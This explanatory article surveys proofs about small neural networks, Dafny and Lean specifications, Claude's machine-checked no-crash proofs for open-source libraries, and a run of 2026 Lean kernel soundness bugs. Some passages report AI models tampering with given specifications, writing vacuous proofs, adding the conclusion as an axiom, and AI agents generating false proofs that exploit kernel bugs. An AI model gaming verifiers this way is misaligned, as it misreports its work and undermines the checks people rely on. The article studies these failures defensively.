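The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64 × 64 table. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of the table, so replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error.

But computing the table requires multiplying several smaller tables of weights, which takes time. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues tried approximating each smaller table by its main pattern. Each approximation left a small residue with no structure they could describe. The program therefore had to calculate the error limit for the worst possible combination of residues. That limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

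This happens because the residues mostly cancel in the network, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up unless it can rule that out with little computation. For example, if 10,000 residues are each 0.01 in size and have random signs, their total is typically about 1, but it would be 100 if all the signs agreed. Checking every residue would rule out the worst case, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel.

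Gross told Filan about two possible remedies. Developers could train networks further to suppress residues that do nothing. They could also try to replace random arrangements with systematic ones whose overlap is easy to bound, if the apparent noise comes from another part of the network doing useful work. Gross had not found a "fundamental total obstacle" to larger proofs, but neither remedy had yet produced such a proof.

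### Modular addition and group operations

Unlike most transformers, the networks above have no layer of ReLU or similar units. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a ReLU layer in transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. These transformers give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so the answer for 40 and 30 is 11. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

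Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles, one from each ReLU unit. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), where k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The cosine is largest when c is the correct answer.

The standard bound on the error of such an approximation depends only on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. Computing it takes one pass over the units and no runs of the network. In the main network, the proved bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose but informative, since a layer that output nothing would have an error of 100%. It applies only to the layer's output, so it does not show how often the whole network is right.

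Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy bounds in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* for networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. The networks have one hidden layer and are not transformers. The proof builds an idealized network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, running it once establishes the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every input. A program then calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

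This took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Of 100 trained networks, 45 got a bound of at least 95%, but the average was only 50.4% because many others got 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit their explanation. An earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time, even though it had identified real features of the weights. A poor bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have set the bound far below the network's true accuracy.

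### Attempts on larger models

In all this work, people wrote a new proof strategy for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network trained to describe the activity in all layers of a model with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model.

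The difficulty is again that errors accumulate. If the description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to L, the limit for the next layer is

L × ε + the new error made there

If each layer doubled an error, ten layers would multiply the initial error by 1,024. The researchers tested the idea mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They got informative bounds within single layers of ReLU-type units, but none for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features act on the same unit. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, which should make later proofs easier.

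Other researchers have proved narrower statements about language models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied GPT-2 and four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They bounded how far an interpretable stand-in for part of a layer can differ from the original when synonyms replace words in a given sentence, but they did not bound accuracy. In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers until, in their view, the stand-in arguably no longer supported meaningful interpretation. They also had to treat each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot follow the changes through the whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise certify statements about attention only in a limited neighborhood of one input.

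Even tiny networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers have put substantial effort into it without fully understanding it, and the largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. This doesn't contradict the bounds for the much larger transformers above, because ARC's goal is different. It wants to estimate accuracy from the weights as precisely as running the network on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. ARC would consider doing this for the 432-parameter network "a major research breakthrough."

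### A measure of understanding or a route to guarantees

Gross told Filan that the project began as a way to get proofs about networks and "morphed" into a way to measure how well people understand them. Gross and colleagues present it mainly as a measure of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of interpretability, also discusses it as a way to judge explanations.

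The evidence for this use is fairly good. When their proofs failed, Wu and colleagues found networks they had wrongly thought they understood. A proof is also hard to game. If an AI system explains another network, people may struggle to tell whether the explanation is right, but they can check a bound and count the operations. The measure doesn't include the work of finding the proof, though. A proof that takes seconds to check may depend on months of study or on a crosscoder that took a lot of compute to train.

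The method has produced guarantees only for toy tasks. For a language model in use, the number of possible inputs grows with every word of context, and residues can accumulate across its many layers. Most requests also have no formula for the right answer. Researchers could instead prove a bound on how well a model predicts a fixed collection of text, but that would not show that its answers are true or safe.

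One response is to give up certainty. Gross and colleagues suggest assuming that residues behave typically rather than as badly as possible. ARC, which funded their project, now works on estimates of this kind. Its *Competing with sampling* describes the goal it adopted in 2025, which is to outperform random sampling in understanding what networks output. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress on networks with random weights. These estimates could be far closer to the truth than a proved bound, but they could also be wrong.

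## What can be proved about a small program that a model writes?

Researchers had to work out how the small transformers operate before they could prove anything about them. But a person or AI system that writes a program can also write down why it works, and a verifier can check that explanation.

### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

The specification of a function usually has two parts. A precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition states what will be true of the result. These are the P and R in Hoare's P{Q}R. The following function, written in Dafny, finds the first position of the number `key` in a list called `a`:

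```
method Find(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
  requires exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == key
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != key
{
  i := 0;
  while a[i] != key
    invariant 0 <= i < a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != key
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that `key` occurs somewhere in the list. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions that position `i` holds `key` and that no earlier position does.

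The loop is the hard part, because it may run once or a billion times. Its invariants, the facts that stay true on every pass, are that i is a position in the list and that no position before i holds `key`. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariants hold at the start. There are no positions before 0, and the list is not empty because it contains `key`.
2. Each pass preserves them. The loop continues only if position i does not hold `key`. Since no earlier position holds it either, `key` must come later, so i + 1 is still a position in the list.
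3. They give the right result at the end. The loop stops when position i holds `key`, and the second invariant rules out every earlier position.

These three arguments cover lists of every length. The `decreases` line is used to prove that the loop stops, which Hoare's notation did not cover. The quantity `a.Length - i` falls by 1 on each pass and cannot drop below zero, so the loop must stop.

Without the second invariant, the function would work as before, but the proof would fail. Dafny relies only on the invariants for information about earlier passes, so it could no longer prove that the search hadn't skipped a match.

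### Dividing the work between solver and proof writer

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, separates verification languages into two groups. In Dafny and Verus, the program's author annotates the code and an SMT solver searches for the proof. The annotations, which include invariants and sometimes extra assertions to guide the solver, are "ghost" code and have no effect when the program runs. In Lean, the author writes the proof as a series of tactics, commands such as "split into cases" or "use induction", and the kernel checks the result. Rocq works similarly.

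The boundary is not strict. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes F\*, a language that combines a solver with tactics, and Isabelle, a proof assistant with powerful built-in automation.

Solvers save a lot of writing, but their proofs can be fragile. According to Lean (2026), Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but small edits to a program could break a proof about the whole program. Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started Lean in 2013 to merge interactive and automated proving.

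The drawback of proof assistants has been the human labor they require. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage of automating that labor, in which Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to act as its "project manager".

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A much larger project followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. Claude had not written these libraries, but the method does not depend on who wrote the code.

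The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to detect crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project collects such tests for open-source software. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input, and Claude wrote a proof of the statement, which Rocq's kernel checked.

An entry point is where a fuzz test passes data to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the claim that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

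Each condition leaves something out:

| Condition of the proof | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|
| The 239 entry points | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger files |
| Programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design | The different machine code that the same source produces for x86 or ARM processors |
| A mathematical model of a Linux process | Cases where the real Linux behaves differently from the model |
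| A single thread | Errors that arise when two threads change the same data at once |
| Static binaries, which contain all their library code | Programs that load shared libraries when they start |
| A fixed memory budget | Runs with a different amount of memory |

Anthropic also released specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove, so the 239 are the successes from a larger set. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies only to the repaired code.

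*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion. No person could read either amount, but nobody needs to as long as the proof checker's kernel works and people have read the specifications and the models of the processor and Linux.

#### Why verify compiled code?

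Proofs about source code usually assume that the compiler translates it correctly. Keles points out that compilers have many bugs, and that a proof about the compiled program removes the need to trust them. Such a proof also removes the need for a separate formal model of every programming language, since programs in all of them compile to the same kind of machine code.

RISC-V is easier to model than x86, but far fewer computers use it. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and argues that working on compiled code dramatically reduces the trusted base. Keles considers the remaining base "still huge" because it includes descriptions of the processor and Linux that themselves need checking.

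### Not crashing and being right

A proof that a program never crashes rules out a dangerous class of security holes, but it establishes little about whether the output is correct, except where the test contains an assertion about it. For example, a decompression program could return an empty file for every input and never crash.

Errors in a program that a model writes are also hard to find by other means. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

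OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes two stronger results from the October project. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, conforms to the published standard for its data format. The program that returns empty files would fail to meet that standard. But the standard is written in English, so the result depends on whether it was translated faithfully into logic.

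In another project, AI wrote an interpreter for part of Python, together with a proof in Verus that the interpreter follows the semantics of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed for roughly 850 programs, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases.

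### Which part does the model write?

A verified program consists of a specification, code and a proof. Benchmarks differ in how many of the three the model has to supply, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) makes clear:

| The model receives | The model writes | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and code | Proof | DafnyBench, AutoVerus, VeruSAGE |
| Specification | Code and proof | Vericoding, *AlgoVeri*, Lean4Commit0 |
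| Description of the task | Specification, code and proof | VERINA, CLEVER |

The main task in DafnyBench (2024), the oldest of these benchmarks, is to fill in missing annotations such as loop invariants. Vericoding is much larger, with 12,504 specifications, and Lean4Commit0 takes its tasks from real software libraries. VeriSoftBench (2026) is also closer to realistic work, because its proofs depend on the definitions of a whole Lean project instead of a single short function.

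Only VERINA and CLEVER test whether a model can turn a plain-language request into a verified program. A high score on the other benchmarks shows that a model can satisfy a specification someone else wrote. The difference matters because a verifier rejects wrong code and proofs but may accept a wrong specification.

Results from related tasks suggest that wrong specifications are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful. On SysMoBench, which asks models to describe real systems in the specification language TLA+, frontier models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

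Even when the specification is given, a model may tamper with it, so *AxDafny* (2026) checks for altered specifications and vacuous proofs. It then translates the verified programs into Python and runs them on tests from a programming contest, with a time limit. Some programs fail because they are too slow, which their proofs do not rule out. The tests can also expose a specification that omits part of the task.

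### How specifications fail

A specification can be **too weak**. Without its second `ensures` line, the specification of `Find` would also allow a function that returns the last position of `key`, or a random match. That would be harmless if the caller could use any match, but not if it needed the earliest entry in a log.

A specification is **vacuous** if no input satisfies its precondition, because every program then meets it. Contradictory requirements may be hard to notice. For example, a function might require a strictly increasing list of numbers and also require that `key` occur in it twice. Either condition is reasonable alone, but no list satisfies both. Tolmach and Klaus add a related case, an invariant that holds only because the program never reaches the state that matters.

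A shop wants to give free delivery on orders of $100 or more, but the code tests for `total > 100`. If a model writes the specification by describing what the code does, the specification will contain the same error. The proof will succeed, and a customer who spends exactly $100 will still pay for delivery.

A specification may also be too strong and reject correct results. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus. The study found this fault, missing assumptions about inputs, and postconditions that accepted wrong outputs. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

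### Checking the specification

One way to check the specification is to alter the program and see whether the proof fails. If `Find` starts at position 1 instead of 0, Dafny can't establish the second invariant, because the search has skipped position 0. If a program that gives wrong answers still verifies, the specification is too weak.

A broken proof is less informative, because the invariants may not fit the altered program. If the version of `Find` without its second `ensures` line were changed to search backward from the end, the old invariants would fail and the proof would break. With new invariants, the altered program would verify, even though it returns the last match instead of the first. A thorough check must therefore let the prover repair the proof for each alteration.

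This method would also mislead someone testing the delivery rule. Changing `>` to `≥` corrects the program but breaks the proof, because the specification contains the original mistake. The tester would see the broken proof as evidence that the specification is strong.

Examples taken from the request instead of the code would reveal the problem. The specification should accept free delivery on an order of exactly $100, but it doesn't. More generally, a tester can try the specification on pairs of inputs and outputs and check that it accepts the right pairs and rejects the wrong ones, without proving anything about the program.

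A solver can check a specification for vacuity by looking for an input that satisfies the precondition. If it proves that none exists, the specification is worthless. Finding one rules out only complete vacuity, since the precondition may still exclude nearly everything users will enter.

A solver can also test whether the specification allows only one answer for each input. Suppose two different positions both satisfied the postconditions of `Find`. The earlier one would hold `key`, but the later one satisfies the second postcondition only if no earlier position holds `key`. So `Find` has only one acceptable answer for each input. This check doesn't suit tasks with several good answers, such as finding a shortest route between two towns. The faulty delivery rule would also pass, because it gives a definite answer for every order.

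*DafnyCert* (2026) aims to certify the strength of Dafny specifications. But no such method can determine from the code alone what the customer wanted.

### Has the bottleneck moved?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part of verification is choosing what to prove and building an accurate formal model. Their example is a queue shared by several threads. Before proving that it works, someone has to decide whether to prove memory safety or the order in which items leave, whether memory can run out, and which operations count as a single step.

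They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification and security audits, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that this work still needs experts. But some of their evidence comes from other groups. When the SysMoBench team asked Claude to describe the method that Etcd, a widely used database, uses to keep its copies consistent, Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original paper on the method. That specification passed every automatic check but reflected little of Etcd's code.

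#### Connecting the model to the code

Tolmach and Klaus recommend using ordinary software that follows fixed rules to translate code into a formal model. If a rule is wrong, correcting it fixes every translation, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. *AutoSpec* (2026) does this with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean.

An easier check is to run the model and the original program on the same inputs and compare the results. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including details such as C's unsigned arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the finished work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of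 CPython.

#### Specifications without human judgment

For some tasks, software can generate the specification. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a program produced correctness specifications for 1,276 translations, so nobody had to define "correct" for each one. Theorem concludes that verified software engineering can grow without additional human oversight.

Theorem also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, and translation is especially well suited to verification because a translation can be checked against the original program. It is correct if it means the same thing. The October project had a similar advantage because its fuzz tests checked whether a library crashed, which requires no knowledge of what the library is for. A new program has no original to match, and its users will usually want it to do more than avoid crashing.

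#### Bugs found while trying to prove things

Proof attempts are already useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize a set of Anthropic's programming tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors between parallel operations. OpenNET reports that the October project found hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in the XML-reading library libexpat.

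Andrews and Zhang's project produced 418 bug reports about CPython. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Writing proofs uncovers such bugs partly because the writer has to deal with odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of the Monad blockchain found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

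These successes are compatible with Tolmach and Klaus's argument. A developer can confirm a bug by running the program, even if the attempted proof used a poor model or a weak specification. A claim that the program is correct has no such independent check, so it depends on both the model and the specification being right. This is partly why Keles trusts reports of bugs more readily than announcements of verified software. Keles is still optimistic about the technology, and wants developers to state which properties of a program they have proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

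## Can the proof checker be wrong?

Nobody can read 180 million lines of proof, so confidence in the results about open-source libraries depends on the program that accepted them. Proof assistants keep the kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs, small so that people can inspect it and write independent versions. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the commands in a proof script produce a complete proof in Lean's basic logic, which the kernel then checks. If a bug in a command produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it.

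The parts around the kernel can still mislead people in other ways:

- The parser and related software turn text into formulas. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the natural numbers or basic operations and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.
- Libraries supply definitions. The kernel checks a library's proofs, but a wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it.
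- Lean has three standard axioms, and anyone can add more, including false ones.
- The compiler turns Lean programs into fast machine code. An error in it can affect a proof only if the proof relies on running such code.

The logic itself also has to be consistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Werner that gives some reassurance. Werner shows how to translate standard set theory into the kind of logic that Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. The Lean bugs described below were programming errors, not flaws in the logic.

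### Kernel bugs in 2026

Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, which had a history of soundness bugs. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported such a bug in Lean 3's kernel over its release history. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel to improve performance and introduced some bugs in the process. One addition was support for nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways to build its values. It is nested if it refers to itself inside another type, like a tree that contains a list of smaller trees.

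In March 2026, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 reported seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. A single such proof makes it possible to prove any statement in the system, since a contradiction entails everything. One difference is that Rocq's kernel has to check that recursive functions stop, while Lean handles recursion outside its kernel. But finding no bug in Lean's kernel is only weak evidence that it has none.

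On July 22, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already subvert the check in more direct ways.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean and an independent checker both accepted Kumar's proof that the conjecture is false. Brossard (2026) pointed out in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the proof did not depend on any added axioms.

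Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug and reported it on July 28. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, which the kernel processes by generating a simpler auxiliary type. This step could drop some of the original type's arguments, and the kernel never checked that those arguments had the right type. Lean's ordinary front end does check them, so anyone writing a proof in the usual way would have got an error message. Only a program that sent its declaration directly to the kernel could trigger the bug.

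People found more bugs as they looked for them. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), released on August 10, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could also affect users of comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

On August 21, Lean (2026) fixed two more kernel bugs in version 4.33.1. One was in a test of whether an expression is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no", and the kernel skipped a safety check. This is similar to treating a solver's "unknown" as "false". A copy of the faulty test in another file needed a separate fix.

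The other bug involved the kernel's record of expressions it had found equal. The kernel chained these results, so the outcome of a check could depend on earlier checks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different false proofs based on it.

Version 4.33.1 also dealt with faults outside the kernel's logic. A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime, the software that supports a running Lean program, could overflow and corrupt memory. Some official Lean releases for Linux used an old library for large-number arithmetic whose bugs could produce wrong results in rare cases.

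### When does a second checker help?

Users can export a Lean proof and give it to another checker. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Its results on four of these faults were mixed:

| Fault in the official checker | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested type (the Collatz file) | No, because the version in use had a separate bug |
| Wrong answer about whether an expression is a proposition | No |
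| Equality results that depended on earlier questions | Yes |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Yes, because nanoda does not use that runtime |

If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, they would together miss only one in a million. That calculation is reasonable for accidental errors, but not when the proof writer is looking for weaknesses, because the writer can find one bug in each checker and exploit both in the same file.

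Kumar's file did this. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean skipped but failed to verify a type name inside it, so it accepted the argument. Jeremy Chen had already reported this nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

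Adding checkers helps only if their errors differ. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, copied the official kernel's method for inductive types, so it had the same bug. However, Lean's developers believe it did not have the proposition-test bug that nanoda and the official kernel shared.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of independent checkers. Paulson compares storing complete proofs for a second program to check to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

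Two days after that post, de Moura reported that OpenAI's AI had found several more bugs in the code of Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can reject proofs that the first wrongly accepts. But these bugs were found by attacking the kernel, not because two checkers had disagreed about a theorem that someone wanted to prove.

### How much belongs in the kernel?

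Paulson objects more broadly that systems like Lean and Rocq put too much in the kernel. Isabelle's kernel contains only a few basic principles, and its developers constructed inductive types and recursive functions from these. This took far more work than adding them to the kernel, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people mainly concerned with soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had fewer such bugs, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

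After the Collatz file appeared, some people suggested that Lean restrict the programs that construct proofs, so that nobody could send the kernel a bad declaration. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations without help from other software, and it should do so in its own process. De Moura considers this separation one of the main advantages of storing complete proofs.

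De Moura argues convincingly about where to put the defense, but isolating the kernel doesn't fix bugs inside it. Lean (2026) acknowledges in its notes for version 4.32.2 that the Collatz bug could be exploited even with comparator. A simpler kernel would leave fewer places for such bugs, and recent work suggests Lean can move toward one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a tool that constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs.

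#### Verifying the kernel

Developers can also verify a kernel. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote the program and proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that there are mathematical objects for which all the accepted statements are true. Since a contradiction is never true, con-leche cannot accept one if the set theory is consistent.

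Con-leche is fast enough for everyday use. It checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. In November, mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The guarantee has two weak points. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Con-leche runs as compiled code, so an error in Lean's compiler or runtime could make it behave differently from the verified program. To address this second problem, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share the same error, so checking a proof with both con-leche and con-ron gives good protection.

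### A false proof without a kernel bug

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short Lean "proof" of a theorem whose real formal proof took 13 million lines. Lean displayed the blue check marks that normally mean it has accepted a proof, although this time the kernel had no bug.

The problem was in a function that extracts part of a text. By its logical definition, the function returns an empty text when the requested position is far beyond the end, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code, a feature called native evaluation, because this can be much faster than calculating in the kernel. One part of the proof used the logical definition and another used the compiled version, so together they proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement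 follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found the error while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

A user could have noticed the trick by asking Lean to list the proof's axioms. Native evaluation adds an axiom to the list, because the kernel accepts the compiled result without checking it. The user then has to trust the compiler and every function whose compiled version replaces its logical definition. According to Lean's reference manual, external checkers cannot check such proofs because they don't have access to the Lean compiler.

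### Solvers and certificates

SMT solvers such as Z3 often return an answer with no separate proof, so the user has to trust the whole program, including its complicated search. A "sat" answer is easy to check if the solver also supplies values that make the formulas true. *Once4All* (2025), which looks for bugs in Z3 and another solver, cvc5, turns on options that test those values. But an "unsat" answer comes with no values to test.

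A wrong "unsat" from Z3 could lead VeriCoT to approve a step that doesn't follow. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that Z3 gives wrong "unsat" answers for some whole-number problems with division, but only under two settings that are off by default. Neural network verifiers have a similar weakness when they report that a property holds without supplying a proof.

The remedy is a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For Charlie's age, the solver has to show that the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true. They can be written as three inequalities:

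- age + birth year ≤ 2023
- −birth year ≤ −2005
- −age < −18

The left sides add up to 0, because age and birth year cancel, and the right sides add up to 2023 − 2005 − 18, which is also 0. Since the last inequality is strict, the sum is 0 < 0, which is impossible. The certificate can be the instruction to add these three lines. The checker has to do the addition, but it doesn't need any information about how the solver found the combination.

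Certificate checkers can have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes one that accepted a "proof" that the following formula can never be true:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)

In fact the formula is true whenever x₂ is true. As a remedy, the researchers had AI agents build verified checkers, which rejected all the bad certificates.

*Keel* (2026) compares a verified certificate checker, also called Keel, with an unverified one. Both check proofs that accompany programs meant to run inside the Linux kernel. The researchers randomly altered valid certificates and ran both checkers on about 64 million of them. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory, while the test exposed several bugs in the unverified checker. These results provide evidence about one assumption of Keel's proof, that the compiled program behaves like the formal model, but they don't strengthen the proof itself.

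Even a perfect checker can approve a certificate for the wrong problem. Users often ask a solver several questions in one session, using commands to withdraw old assumptions before adding new ones. A new solver called Sundance ignored those commands. Suppose a user asks whether a number can be greater than 5, withdraws that assumption, and then asks whether a number can be less than 3. Both answers should be yes. A solver that keeps both assumptions will correctly prove that no number satisfies both, and a checker that is given only this combined problem will accept the proof.

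### Accidents and searches for weaknesses

A kernel bug is a small risk for someone writing an ordinary proof. Only programs that construct declarations in unusual ways could reach the Collatz bug and the others de Moura described, and Lean's front end would normally catch an accidental error of this kind. The risk is larger when a proof writer searches for anything the kernel will accept. AI systems are good at such searches, and de Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening."

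Lean's manual separates "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. This is a sensible precaution, but the known attacks came from people who were looking for bugs. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Kim and colleagues observed GPT-5 adding the conclusion as an axiom, but this is a much cruder shortcut, and a list of axioms would reveal it.

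Xena recommends asking four questions about AI-generated Lean code, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim? No number of kernels can settle this. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got a deliberately misleading version of a famous conjecture past six kernel checks.
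2. Does the code compile? The user should compile it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because building a Lean project can run arbitrary code, including code that deletes files.
3. Does the proof use only the expected axioms? Lean's three standard ones are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The name `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing.
4. Does a second kernel accept the proof?

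Comparator combines several of these checks. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it. It then runs the kernel on the exported proof outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. This protects against a submission that changes the meaning of the statement, if the user wrote the right statement and the sandbox is secure.

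Artificial Wasteland, a website that backs its claims with 26 Lean files, applied the four questions to itself. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Lean also listed the axiom `Classical.choice` for eight theorems whose descriptions on the site omitted it. In one example, the cause was a new version of Lean that had changed how it proves a basic fact about numbers. A longer list of axioms is therefore not necessarily suspicious, but an axiom outside the standard three needs an explanation.

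Even compiling the largest proofs can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels does not scale to developments of this size, and one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines. Lean's developers are working on more compact export formats and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

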